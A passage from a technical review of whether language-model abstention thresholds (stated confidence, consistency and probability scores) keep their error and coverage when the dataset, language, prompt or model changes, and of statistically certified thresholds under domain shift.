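| Best match | 0.625 | 0.601 | 0.576 | 0.699 | 0.699 | 0.699 |
| Similarity of replies | 0.403 | 0.312 | 0.605 | 0.392 | 0.209 | 0.700 |

Thresholds transferred well between the two kinds of entailment score, but a threshold set on the similarity of replies worked very badly for both. An F1 of 0.209 means that the system kept only 12% or 13% of the correct sentences, whether the accuracy of the sentences it kept was the original 54%, 100%, or anything in between.

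The cause is the scale. Cosine similarity, which compares numerical summaries of two texts, runs from −1 to 1, and Bouchard and colleagues rescale it to run from 0 to 1. Two unrelated replies with a similarity of 0 therefore score 0.5, and most pairs of replies to the same question score much higher. On the biographies, 41% of the sentences were right and the signal's ECE was 0.53, so if the scores were too high throughout, they averaged about 0.94. An entailment score can easily be close to 0, because a sampled answer may not mention the fact in question. A threshold high enough to separate similarity scores is therefore far too strict for entailment.

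Moving a threshold in the opposite direction did little damage, partly because performance was measured by F1. A threshold that is too low keeps every answer, which already gives a respectable F1 of about 0.58 or 0.70, whereas one that is too high can push F1 below that level. For an operator with a strict limit on errors, the low threshold would do more damage because it would break the limit.

The pattern was the same for claims, but milder. Using a threshold from closeness centrality reduced the F1 of entailment from 0.840 to 0.757 on the biographies and from 0.844 to 0.756 on science and geography.

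### A target error rate carried over to biographies

A limit on errors is closer to what most operators want than a high F1. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) tested whether a threshold tuned to limit errors carries over to another question set. Its system asks the model to state its confidence in every claim of a long answer. If a claim falls below the threshold, the system replaces it with a vaguer version that meets the threshold, such as a birth year instead of an exact date, or removes it if no version does.

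To set the threshold, the researchers first find the lowest threshold at which the system's output is right for each claim in the tuning set. This is 0 if the claim is right as written. They then sort these values and, for n claims and a target error α, take the value at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For example, suppose nine claims have the values 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95. With a target of 20%, the researchers take the eighth value, 0.80, and only the last claim stays wrong.

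This rule counts a removed claim as a success, so the error it controls is a share of all the original claims. Selective error, the share of wrong claims among those the user sees, can be higher. If the system removes 50 of 100 claims and 10 of the remaining 50 are wrong, the controlled error is 10% but the selective error is 20%.

Goren and colleagues tested transfer from LongFact to FactScore. LongFact has open-ended questions on 38 subjects, including astronomy, biology and computer science, while FactScore asks for biographies. When the researchers tuned and tested on the same collection of prompts, the average error was close to the target error. They used 30% of the prompts for tuning and repeated the process 100 times for each of five models.

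With thresholds from LongFact, the error on FactScore was further from the targets, but Goren and colleagues describe it as broadly aligned with them, especially the low ones. They chart the average over the five models.

Close agreement at low error targets is weaker evidence of successful transfer than it may seem, because a very strict threshold removes most claims or makes them vague, which keeps the error low on almost any material. The amount of information that remains is a better test, but the chart of transferred thresholds shows only the error.

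Averaging across models is a bigger problem, because the change of domain affected them differently. The next table gives 100 times the area under the curve of error against retained information, so lower is better. The areas cover somewhat different ranges, so small differences between the two columns mean little.

| Model | LongFact (source) | FactScore (target) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
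| gpt-oss-120b | 29.0 | 44.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27.9 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 14.0 | 40.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.3 | 41.1 |

The biographies were easier than the source questions for GPT-5.2 and harder for the other four models. A transferred threshold could therefore have been too strict for GPT-5.2 and too lenient for Qwen3-30B. These errors would partly cancel in the average across models, but an operator running one model would still face that model's full error.

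The two collections are otherwise mostly alike. Both require long factual answers, and the same procedure splits the answers into claims, elicits confidence and checks the claims against Wikipedia. The source also covers 38 subjects while the target covers only biographies, so transferring a threshold in the opposite direction would have been a harder test.

In ten of the biographies, 81% of the claims by gpt-oss-120b and 92% of those by gpt-oss-20b were wrong or lacked support on Wikipedia before any changes. A threshold of 80 on a scale of 0 to 100 reduced both figures to 64%, but it also removed information, keeping 76% of it in the larger model's answers and only 36% in the smaller one's.

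### Stated confidence on short answers

Luo and colleagues did not move a threshold between datasets, but their other results suggest how a moved threshold would have performed. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward for calibrated confidence, then tested it on HotpotQA and on six datasets it had not trained on. Its ECE was 0.03 on HotpotQA, 0.09 on TriviaQA, 0.33 on GSM8K, 0.36 on SimpleQA (short questions about rare facts) and 0.40 on CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge).

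The last two figures reflect opposite errors. On CommonsenseQA, about 90% of answers were right, so a gap of 0.40 can only mean that the model was underconfident, with an average stated confidence of about 0.5. On SimpleQA, only about 12% were right, so the model must have been overconfident, and its average stated confidence was again close to 0.5. A threshold tuned on HotpotQA would probably have given the two datasets similar coverage, although base accuracy was more than seven times as high on CommonsenseQA as on SimpleQA.

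Choosing a new threshold for each dataset would have fixed only part of this. Of the tenth of its answers that the model was most confident in, 95% were right on CommonsenseQA, 48% on HotpotQA and 12% on SimpleQA. The model got few SimpleQA questions right, and its confidence did a poor job of ranking right answers above wrong ones. Even with a threshold tuned on SimpleQA so that the model answered one question in ten, most of its answers would have been wrong.

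Some systems use a round-number threshold instead of tuning one. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) tests this approach with eleven models on 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. Before answering, the model lists the facts it would need and states its confidence in each. The system lets it answer only if its average confidence reaches the threshold. The table gives averages over the eleven models, with ordinary step-by-step prompting in the top row.

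| Threshold | Coverage | Selective error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 13.1% |
| 0.50 | 94.5% | 11.5% |
| 0.60 | 94.4% | 11.4% |
| 0.70 | 94.3% | 11.4% |
| 0.80 | 93.7% | 11.2% |
| 0.90 | 87.6% | 10.3% |

The choice of threshold between 0.50 and 0.80 hardly matters, because few questions score in that range. Suppose the models stated 0.1 less confidence on every question in a new domain, with everything else unchanged. A threshold of 0.70 would then act like 0.80 does here, and coverage would fall by 0.6 points. A threshold of 0.80 would act like 0.90, and coverage would fall by 6.1 points. A threshold in a sparse part of the scale is less affected by drift than one in a crowded part, but it also removes fewer errors.

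At the threshold of 0.90, the system abstained on an average of about 100 of the 817 questions. By Şenol's count, only 31% of those abstentions prevented an error, and the other 69% withheld a right answer. Şenol also reports supporting results for five of the models on 300 short-answer questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. These results test whether the method works on a second dataset, but they do not show whether a tuned threshold transfers, because the threshold was not tuned on any dataset.

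### When a stronger model takes over

In a cascade, a cheap model answers what it can and passes the rest to a stronger one, so the right threshold depends on both models. The rule that Davidov and colleagues analyse stops the first model when its chance of answering correctly is lower than the value of the fallback. If we ignore costs and the fallback is another model, that value is the second model's chance of answering correctly.

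Suppose the stronger model correctly answers 80% of the questions it receives from the source domain but only 50% of those from the target domain. If we ignore differences between individual questions, the best threshold drops from 0.8 to 0.5, even if the cheap model's scores are perfectly calibrated in both domains. An operator who kept the threshold at 0.8 would pass questions that the cheap model had a 70% chance of answering correctly to a model that gets half of them wrong. Davidov and colleagues assume a fixed value for the fallback and leave a varying value to future work.

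### Where transfer held and where it failed

The next table sets the main experiments side by side.

| Experiment | Signal | Task and answer format | Base accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidov and colleagues: halves of one dataset | Internal activations | Same | Same | Abstention rate within 1.2 points on average |
| Luo and colleagues: MedQA tuning questions to MedQA test questions | Stated confidence | Same | Similar | Accuracy from 81% to 72% for one model, 79% both times for another |
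| Goren and colleagues: LongFact to FactScore | Stated confidence | Long factual answers in both | Probably lower for four models, higher for one | Average error broadly near the target |
| Bouchard and colleagues: science and geography to biographies, by claim | Consistency | Long factual answers in both | 73% to 69% | F1 up to 0.028 below that of a tuned threshold |
| Bouchard and colleagues: the same move, by sentence | Consistency | Long factual answers in both | 54% to 41% | F1 0.007 to 0.049 below that of a tuned threshold |
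| Bouchard and colleagues: one signal to another | Consistency | Same questions | Same | F1 up to 0.49 below that of a tuned threshold |

The most favourable results for transfer between datasets come from similar tasks. Both black-box experiments use long factual answers checked against Wikipedia, including biographies from the same benchmark. Neither moves a threshold from free-form answers to multiple choice, where agreement rates behave very differently. Neither reports coverage and selective error for both the original and the new question set, so readers cannot work out how the shares of right and wrong claims above the threshold changed.

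However, thresholds can transfer badly even between question sets with the same format. Moon's threshold on internal probabilities carried over badly between TriviaQA and PopQA, which both ask for short factual answers, and so did another threshold on internal probabilities between two multiple-choice collections.

Moon's thresholds were too lenient in one direction and too strict in the other, and the sentence results of Bouchard and colleagues fit a similar pattern. Their thresholds from the science and geography questions, where more sentences were right, gave an F1 on the biographies close to that of keeping every sentence, which suggests the thresholds were too lenient there. When the biography thresholds were applied to the science and geography questions, two of the three did worse than keeping every sentence, so they must have discarded too many right ones.

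## Experiments that change the language, prompt, evidence or model

Because two datasets usually differ in several ways, some researchers have kept the questions the same and changed only one of the accompanying evidence, the language, the instructions or the model. Only the video experiment below tests a threshold on a black-box signal. The others use option probabilities or a mixture that includes internal values, but a threshold acts on those scores in the same way.

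### Fewer video frames

Ortiz gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 questions about short videos, each with five answer options. The questions were split equally among why something happened, the order of events, and what was visible. The model saw up to 18 frames of each video in one run and six in another, and stated its confidence with every answer. The questions, prompt and model stayed the same, so the difference between the runs should come almost entirely from the missing frames.

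Ortiz used the 18-frame run to choose a threshold of about 0.706, aiming for an error of at most 10%, then applied it to the six-frame run. The counts in the table follow from the published percentages.

| Questions | Accuracy before abstention, 18 frames | Accuracy before abstention, 6 frames | Coverage, 18 frames | Coverage, 6 frames | Selective error, 18 frames | Selective error, 6 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
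| All | 76% | 73% | 63.7% | 53.7% | 9.4% (18 of 191) | 9.3% (15 of 161) |
| Causes | 80% | 77% | 57% | 40% | 5.3% (3 of 57) | 2.5% (1 of 40) |
| Order of events | 63% | 60% | 53% | 40% | 17.0% (9 of 53) | 7.5% (3 of 40) |
| Description | 86% | 80% | 81% | 81% | 7.4% (6 of 81) | 13.6% (11 of 81) |

Error stayed about the same when the threshold was transferred, but coverage changed. Tuning on six frames instead gave almost the same threshold, 0.705, and coverage then rose by ten points when the model received all the frames.

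Ortiz concludes that the model's confidence does not track the evidence, because cutting the number of frames by 67% reduced coverage by only 16% of its original value and left median confidence at 0.9. But a calibrated score should follow the chance of a right answer, which need not fall in proportion to the number of frames. Ortiz acknowledges that videos can be repetitive and that a few frames may be enough for many questions. Accuracy before abstention fell by about four points and mean stated confidence by about three, from 0.832 to 0.804.

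The median is also a poor measure here because the scores cluster. In the 18-frame run, all but two of the 191 answers that passed the threshold had a stated confidence of at least 0.9. With six frames, the share of answers at or above 0.9 fell from 64% to 55%, but the error rate among them was nearly the same, at 8.8% compared with 9.0% for 18 frames.

The error stayed about the same with six frames as with 18 because two changes offset each other. With six frames, the model gave fewer right answers for every wrong one, 2.7 instead of 3.2. But the threshold let through a smaller share of the wrong answers, 19% instead of 26%, while the share of right answers that passed fell from 77% to 69%. The threshold therefore multiplied the ratio of right to wrong answers by 3.7 instead of 3.0.

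This was a mild test, however, because the lower accuracy would have raised the error only to about 11% if the threshold had filtered no better than before. With 15 errors in 161 answers, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 6% to 15%, so the experiment could not have distinguished the two outcomes.

The results also varied by type of question. On descriptive questions, coverage stayed at 81% while errors rose from six to 11, the pattern Ortiz warns about. The increase could be due to chance, but an operator whose users asked mostly descriptive questions could not rely on the overall result.

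Ortiz illustrates overconfidence with a question about how one dog holds another down. Given 18 frames, the model answered correctly with a stated confidence of 1.00. Given six, it answered wrongly with a stated confidence of 0.70, which is high for a wrong answer but just below the threshold, so the system would have withheld the answer.

The conclusion fits another signal in the study better. In separate runs, Ortiz had the model answer with a single letter and recorded the probability of the chosen option. With six frames from only the first half of each video, accuracy fell from 82% to 77%, while the mean probability fell only from 0.871 to 0.861. With six frames from the second half, accuracy was 79% and the mean probability was 0.872. A threshold on this signal would probably have kept its coverage and let through more errors. The threshold on stated confidence worked better on the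 same half-videos, with errors of 8.9% and 10.3% at about 52% coverage.

### An English threshold in other languages

Translated datasets let researchers change the language of a question while keeping its meaning. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used two such datasets in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*. MASSIVE contains requests to a voice assistant in 51 languages, and the model must assign each to one of 59 purposes, such as setting an alarm. XNLI covers 15 languages, and the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

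The researchers ran OpenAI's gpt-6-luna through an interface that returns a probability for each option. They used the probability of the chosen option as the score, not a confidence stated by the model. The instructions and options stayed in English. For each dataset, they found the lowest threshold that kept the error at or below 5% on one part of the English questions, then applied it to the remaining questions in every language.

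| Dataset | English threshold | English coverage and error | Lowest coverage | Highest error | Languages with an error above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASSIVE | 0.74 | 72%, 0% | 42% (Javanese) | 11% (Albanian) | 12 of 51 |
| XNLI | 0.98 | 45%, 9% | 26% (Urdu) | 29% (Turkish) | 15 of 15 |

A change of language does not explain every miss, since the XNLI threshold exceeded its limit in English too. The samples were also small, and the Albanian figure represents only four errors in 37 answers. When Yao and colleagues repeated the MASSIVE test with 200 random splits, the English threshold gave an error rate above 5% in 69% of the combinations of language and split, and in 56% of the splits for English itself. Thresholds tuned separately for each language missed the limit in 47% of cases on average. Choosing the lowest threshold that meets a limit on about 75 questions favours thresholds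 that met it by luck, which would cause many misses even without a change of language.

Yao and colleagues also ran a larger study with 1,000 MASSIVE requests in each language, three companies' models and a fixed threshold of 0.9. English had the highest coverage for all three companies' models. The table compares English with Swahili, and the last column shows the results after another model, GPT-5.4 mini, translated the Swahili requests into English. Each cell gives coverage followed by selective error.

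| Model | English | Swahili | Swahili translated into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 59%, 5.1% | 36%, 5.8% | 58%, 7.1% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 75%, 3.6% | 41%, 5.2% | 72%, 4.8% |
| Perplexity Decider | 78%, 3.6% | 48%, 4.0% | 76%, 6.1% |

Before translation, Swahili speakers would have received far fewer automatic answers, but those answers were nearly as reliable as the English ones. Across the 50 other languages and three models, the highest error was 8.2%.

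Lower accuracy accounts for only part of the lost coverage. Among requests that a model classified correctly in both English and another language, the English version passed the threshold 8.6 to 11.7 points more often on average. For example, gpt-6-luna correctly classified a question about the time in all three languages tried, but with a probability of 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese.

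Coverage for gpt-6-luna was up to 32 points lower in other languages than in English, but calibration error would not have revealed this, because the model's ECE in each language was within 1.8 points of the English figure. A model can be equally well calibrated in two languages and still give lower confidence scores in the one where it is less accurate.

Whether the error also carries over depends on how the scores of wrong answers change. The next table gives the shares of gpt-6-luna's right and wrong answers that passed a threshold of 0.9, calculated from the published accuracy, coverage and error.

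| Dataset and language | Right answers that passed | Wrong answers that passed | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASSIVE, English | 72% | 14% | 5% |
| MASSIVE, Swahili | 51% | 6% | 6% |
| XNLI, English | 74% | 43% | 11% |
| XNLI, Swahili | 62% | 45% | 28% |

When the same model was moved from English to Swahili, the error among accepted answers barely changed on MASSIVE but more than doubled on XNLI. On MASSIVE, the scores of wrong answers fell along with accuracy, so the threshold rejected a larger share of them. On XNLI, right answers scored lower in Swahili, but wrong ones passed about as often as in English, so the error rose even though coverage dropped from 68% to 56%.

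Translating the input into English nearly closed the coverage gap on MASSIVE. Among requests classified correctly in both languages, the English advantage fell to between 0.8 and 1.4 points. Because MASSIVE was originally written in English, translation can recover the original sentences, and 18% of the translations matched them. The improvement remained without these translations.

Translation helped some languages more than others. After translation, Khmer had the lowest coverage on all three models, at 45% to 60%. Extra coverage can also raise the error somewhat, as it did for Swahili, because translation moves wrong answers above the threshold as well as right ones.

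Poor translation into the other languages could have caused some of the original gap. Yao and colleagues checked this with 622 requests written by native speakers of 16 African languages and then translated into English by people. Among requests classified correctly in both versions, the English translations still passed the threshold 25 to 33 points more often than the African-language versions.

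### New instructions for the same questions

Changing only the language of the instructions can also shift the confidence scores. Yao and colleagues translated the question and the descriptions of the options into the language of each request. For gpt-6-luna in Japanese, accuracy stayed at 84% and no answer that passed the 0.9 threshold was wrong, but coverage fell from 56% to 27%. The other two models' scores changed much less.

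*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* reports a harmful change of prompt. The researchers tuned a threshold for Qwen3-4B on ARC Challenge, a set of mostly four-option school science questions. They then kept the threshold and changed the prompt, either making its wording more formal or asking for step-by-step reasoning. The score came from the model's internal probabilities for the options, so this too is indirect evidence about black-box signals.

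| Prompt | Coverage | Selective error | Right answers given per 1,000 questions | Wrong answers given per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 86.9% | 7.3% | 806 | 63 |
| Formal | 90.0% | 7.8% | 830 | 70 |
| Reasoning | 67.4% | 20.3% | 537 | 137 |

The formal wording made little difference. With the reasoning prompt, the error was twice the researchers' 10% limit, even though the system answered fewer questions.

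They think the failure occurred because the reasoning prompt spreads the model's probability more widely, even when its answer is right. That would explain why fewer right answers passed the threshold, but not why more than twice as many wrong ones did. With the default prompt, the model got about 126 of every 1,000 questions wrong before abstention. With the reasoning prompt, 137 wrong answers passed the threshold, so accuracy before abstention must have fallen too.

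That is surprising, because reasoning usually helps a model. A possible cause is that the score compares the probabilities of the answer options, while a model asked to reason may begin its response with something other than an option. If so, the experiment is better evidence about combining this score with this prompt than about reasoning in general.

A new threshold tuned with the reasoning prompt brought the error back within the limit, to 6.7%, but coverage fell to 36%.

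In Ding's figures for GPT-4.1 mini, agreement rates also appear to depend on the prompt. Telling the model to reason step by step raised mean agreement on competition mathematics but lowered it slightly on graduate-level science, so no single threshold adjustment would have matched both changes.

Some models, including Qwen3, let the operator turn reasoning on or off. Althoubi found that Qwen3's wrong answers match each other more often when reasoning is on. The agreement rate also ranked answers slightly less well with reasoning on. On the four question sets other than MATH-500, its AUROC was 0.81 with reasoning and 0.87 without for the 8-billion-parameter version, and 0.83 with reasoning and 0.89 without for the 32-billion-parameter version.

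### A different model behind the same threshold

Althoubi also tested a change of model by fitting a selector on one family of models and applying it to another. A selector is a formula that combines six signals into one confidence score. Three of the signals (the agreement rate, the length of the answer and a count of hedging words) require only text, while the other three use the model's internal values.

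All fitting used MATH-500 and all testing used the other four question sets, so the questions changed as well. But within each column of the next table, the tested models and questions are the same, and only the selector's origin differs. Each cell gives ECE, then AUROC.

| Selector fitted on | Tested on Gemma-3 | Tested on Olmo-3 | Tested on Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 0.148, 0.819 | 0.343, 0.837 | 0.142, 0.728 |
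| Olmo-3 | 0.264, 0.813 | 0.097, 0.870 | 0.152, 0.843 |
| Qwen3 | 0.189, 0.806 | 0.097, 0.864 | 0.099, 0.843 |

Ranking quality usually changed little when a selector was transferred to another model family. In five of the six transfers, AUROC was at most 0.033 below that of the selector fitted on the tested family. In the transfer from Gemma-3 to Qwen3, it dropped from 0.843 to 0.728.

Calibration was less reliable. The Gemma-3 selector had an ECE of 0.343 on Olmo-3, compared with 0.097 for Olmo-3's own selector. But the Qwen3 selector was as well calibrated on Olmo-3 as Olmo-3's own. Reasoning may explain part of the difference. The Olmo-3 models reason before answering and the Gemma-3 models do not, while Althoubi tested Qwen3 with and without reasoning.

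ECE measures only the size of the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, so an ECE of 0.343 could mean that a fixed threshold lets through too many errors or that it withholds too many correct answers. If every score on the new model were 0.34 too high, an answer scored at 0.80 would have a 46% chance of being right, and a threshold of 0.80 would let through many errors. If every score were 0.34 too low, an answer with a 90% chance of being right would score 0.56, and the same threshold would withhold it. Since the ranking was still good, a new threshold could correct most of the damage in either case, but the operator would need questions with known answers to find it.

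The weight given to a signal can even change sign when reasoning is turned on. For Qwen3-8B, the selector gave the log-probability of the answer a weight of +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with it on, although the model's parameters were the same. Althoubi takes this as a sign that high probability predicts errors when reasoning is on. The weights are only weak evidence for this, because each one measures what a signal adds to the other five, not how well it predicts correctness alone.

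A provider may force such a change on operators of commercial models by updating or retiring a version. A new version may differ less from the old one than Gemma-3 does from Olmo-3, but two studies of models that grade texts suggest that version changes matter. Although neither study tested abstention, a grade resembles a stated confidence because both are numbers or verdicts that the model produces without a fixed scale.

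*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of hosted model versions on essay scoring. Scoring harshness changed in all five pairs. The effects had no consistent direction, even within one product line. The update from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 improved a standard measure of scoring agreement, and the update from 4.5 to 4.6 lowered it by more. An operator therefore could not predict the effect of the next update from that of the last.

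*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) separates the effect of a model update from ordinary variation between runs. Changing the version flipped more judgments than rerunning the same version did, by 12 points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. The study proposes testing a new version on a fixed set of items before deploying it.

An operator can apply the same idea to an abstention threshold when only the model changes. This is easier than moving to a new domain because the operator can reuse the labelled questions from the original tuning. The operator has to collect the new model's answers and scores and check the answers against the known ones, but does not have to find new questions or pay experts to answer them.

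The comparison should also allow for variation in the old model. When Yao and colleagues sent the same requests to gpt-6-luna on another day, 6% of the decisions to answer or abstain at a threshold of 0.9 changed, although the model's name was the same. Within a single session, 150 repeated English requests returned identical probabilities. Repeating a run within minutes could therefore understate how much the old model varies from day to day.

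## Statistical guarantees when the questions change

Yao and colleagues tuned thresholds on English questions to a 5% error limit, but more than half exceeded that limit on other English questions from the same dataset. Certification makes such failures rarer by allowing for chance when the operator chooses a threshold. It provides a proven limit on errors, assuming that future questions resemble the ones used for tuning.

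### How to certify a threshold

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a procedure that works with any confidence score, including black-box signals. The operator starts with a list of K candidate thresholds, an error budget α and an acceptable chance of failure δ. For each candidate, the operator counts how many answers to the labelled questions pass (n) and how many of those are wrong (k). The next step is to compute an upper confidence bound U on the selective error. One standard choice, the Clopper-Pearson bound, is the value of U that solves:

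P(at most k of n answers are wrong, if the true error is U) = δ ÷ K

The operator keeps the most permissive threshold whose bound is within the budget. If no bound is low enough, the procedure returns no threshold.

The table applies this to an invented example with 400 labelled questions, using the agreement rate over ten samples as the confidence signal. The budget is 10% and δ is 5%, so each of the five candidates is allowed a 1% chance of failure.

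| Threshold | Answers that pass | Wrong answers | Observed error | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 120 | 3 | 2.5% | 8.1% |
| 0.9 | 180 | 6 | 3.3% | 7.9% |
| 0.8 | 230 | 12 | 5.2% | 9.7% |
| 0.7 | 270 | 21 | 7.8% | 12.4% |
| 0.6 | 300 | 33 | 11.0% | 15.9% |

Going by the observed error, an operator would choose 0.7. The certified threshold is 0.8, which lowers coverage from 67.5% to 57.5%.

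Dividing δ by K corrects for trying several candidates, since each extra candidate is another chance for one to pass by luck. Dong and Shinnou's proof depends on this division and on a list of candidates fixed in advance. The proof does not cover their printed algorithm, which tests each candidate at the full δ and takes the candidates from the scores of the labelled questions.

A less conservative correction is to test the candidates from strictest to most permissive and stop at the first failure, so each test can use the full δ. Basu (2026), in *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction*, compared the two corrections on voice-assistant requests, with 100 candidates and a simpler bound. At a 10% budget, stopping at the first failure raised coverage from 73.8% to 94.0%.

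*I-CALM* (2026) applies both corrections to stated confidence, a black-box signal. Models state only a few distinct numbers, so there are few useful candidate thresholds, and dividing δ among them makes the procedure only slightly more conservative.

### What the guarantee covers

Dong and Shinnou prove that:

P(the procedure returns no threshold, or the true selective error at its threshold is at most α) ≥ 1 − δ

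The probability refers to the random choice of labelled questions. In the example, if many operators each drew their own 400 questions, at most about 5% of them would get a threshold whose true error was above 10%. The guarantee puts no lower limit on coverage.

The guarantee also does not cap the error in every batch of answers. If the true error is 9%, the observed error on the next 200 answers will exceed 10% about a quarter of the time. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) notes that an observed error rate above the budget need not contradict a guarantee about expected error.

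The labelled questions and the future ones must also be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Dong and Shinnou require this of each answer's score and correctness, and also require the model and its sampling settings to stay the same. The more recent *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) still assumes that the questions are exchangeable or drawn independently from one distribution.

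Dong and Shinnou's proof actually uses independence, which is the stronger condition. Suppose ten of the labelled questions are about the same passage. A model that misreads the passage may get all ten wrong, so they provide less evidence than ten unrelated questions, but they count the same in the bound.

### Where a new domain breaks the proof

The proof treats the number of wrong answers among the n that pass as a binomial count, where each answer's probability of being wrong is the selective error in the domain that supplied the labelled questions. The proof therefore bounds this source error. Exchangeability makes the error on future questions equal to the source error, and without it the bound does not limit the future error.

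In the earlier invented example of transfer, selective error rose from 4.8% to 16.7% when only base accuracy fell. With enough labelled source questions, an operator could have certified that the threshold kept selective error at or below 10% on the source domain, and that guarantee would have remained true there. Labelling more source questions would only have brought the bound closer to 4.8%.

*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* proves that, at a fixed threshold, the risk can rise by at most the total variation distance between the two domains, which is the largest difference in the probability of any single event. Risk here means wrong answers given as a share of all questions, not only of those answered. In the same example, this share rose 4.5 points, from 3% to 7.5%. The limit would have allowed a rise of at least 30 points, because the model's error rate before abstention rose from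 20% to 50%. An operator also can't calculate the distance without labels from the target domain.

An operator who assumes that the risk will rise by no more than a certain amount can reserve that much of the budget. When Basu reserved one percentage point of a 10% budget on the voice-assistant requests, coverage fell from 73.8% to 62.7%. A one-point reserve would not have covered the 4.5-point increase in the example.

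### More hard questions than before

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* tests the effect of changing only the mix of questions. The researchers randomly split the 1,172 school science questions of ARC Challenge in half 500 times, each time certifying a threshold on one half and testing it on the other. The score was the model's internal probability for its chosen option, so it was not a black-box signal.

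They sorted the questions into easy, medium and hard thirds by the same score, with the lowest-confidence questions counted as hard. They then certified thresholds on equal numbers from each third and tested them on a mix of 17% easy, 33% medium and 50% hard questions. The error budget was 10%, with a 5% chance of failure allowed. The table gives the average error, followed by the share of trials in which the test error exceeded 10%.

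| Model | One threshold, same mix | One threshold, more hard questions | Separate threshold for each group, more hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.0%, 11% | 9.9%, 47% | 3.4%, 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.7%, 9% | 8.6%, 32% | 3.2%, 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 5.4%, 9% | 5.1%, 15% | 4.7%, 11% |

The 47% for Qwen3-4B overstates the problem. The model's average error was almost exactly at the budget, so many of the failures were probably small.

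The failure rates in the first column are above the intended 5% even though the mix did not change. The researchers attribute this to the small number of labelled questions, about 586 per trial, but a smaller sample raises the bound, which should make the threshold stricter. A more likely cause is that they searched 100 candidates without correcting for the search. They also counted failures by the observed error in the test half, which varies by chance. When the calibration half has unusually few errors, more are left for the test half. In a related test with the same mix, lowering δ from 5% to 2.5% cut Qwen3-4B's failures from 11% to 5.4% and reduced coverage by only two points.

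Defining difficulty by the model's own score also complicates the comparison, because the hard group then consists of the model's low-confidence answers. A separate threshold for that group probably withheld most of them, much as a single stricter threshold would have. The researchers therefore repeated the test using another model's score to define difficulty.

| Model that answered | Model that defined difficulty | One threshold: trials over budget | Separate thresholds: trials over budget |
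|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | 31% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | 36% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B | 39% | 7% |

This is better evidence, because the groups no longer depend on the score that the threshold acts on. A single threshold still failed in at least about a third of trials, and separate thresholds prevented most of the failures.

With separate thresholds, the operator must identify each new question's group before deciding whether to answer. For this definition of difficulty, that means running a second model on every question. Separate thresholds probably also reduce coverage, which the mixture results don't include. In a test with the same mix, the researchers' full method cut Qwen3-4B's coverage from 84.9% to 47.8% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 69.5% to 47.5%. That method also corrects for the number of groups and falls back to broader groups, so separate thresholds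 alone may reduce coverage less.

### One certified threshold for several kinds of task

Only the proportions of question types changed in that experiment. *SHIFT-JEV* (October 2026) tests larger changes, with models that choose from a list of options. The researchers certified a single threshold on six datasets, including news topics, film reviews and science questions. They then tested it in nine other settings, such as sorting bank customers' requests into 77 categories, answering exam questions, and answering familiar questions with an extra option that closely resembled another.

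Each model was fine-tuned three times, giving 27 tests per model. One confidence score was the highest probability the model gave to any option. The other was learned and also used the gap between the two most likely options, the spread of the probabilities and the number of options. Neither is a black-box signal. The budget was 10%, with a 10% chance of failure.

| Model | Score | Tests over budget | Average error | Average coverage |
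|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Highest probability | 15 of 27 | 16.0% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Learned score | 5 of 27 | 6.4% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | Highest probability | 5 of 27 | 7.7% | 55.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Learned score | 3 of 27 | 4.8% | 55.8% |

Within each setting, the two scores ranked answers about equally well. For the smaller model, the average area under the risk-coverage curve was 0.229 for the highest probability and 0.228 for the learned score. So the learned score's advantage must come mainly from its scale, which was more comparable across tasks. This fits the researchers' suggestion that the differing numbers of options cause the problem.

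The learned score kept within the budget partly by withholding every answer on some tasks. In a further test of the score with one of the three fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-0.6B, the model answered no banking requests or financial news questions. It answered 18% of the MMLU exam questions and got 27% of those wrong. The 27 tests are also not independent, because the three versions of each model answered the same questions.

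The learned score's advantage also depended on fine-tuning. With Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, which the researchers had not fine-tuned, a certified threshold on the highest probability never exceeded the 10% budget. They recommend the learned score mainly for fine-tuned models.

Using the stricter of two thresholds everywhere, one certified on four familiar datasets and the other on two less familiar ones, produced the fewest failures. With the learned score, this rule exceeded the budget in three of 27 tests for the smaller model and two for the larger one. The researchers found the rule only while analysing their results, so it needs a fresh test. At a 5% budget, most thresholds certified on the familiar datasets alone withheld every answer, so their nearly perfect record on errors had no practical use.

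*SHIFT-JEV* also includes alarms that monitor for changes without labels. After an alarm, the full system switches to a stricter threshold. For Qwen3-0.6B, it exceeded the budget in 44% of simulated streams of MMLU questions, compared with 98% for the learned score without alarms. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 84% and 100%. Detecting a change is therefore easier than choosing a safe threshold for the new questions.

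### Weighting source questions by similarity

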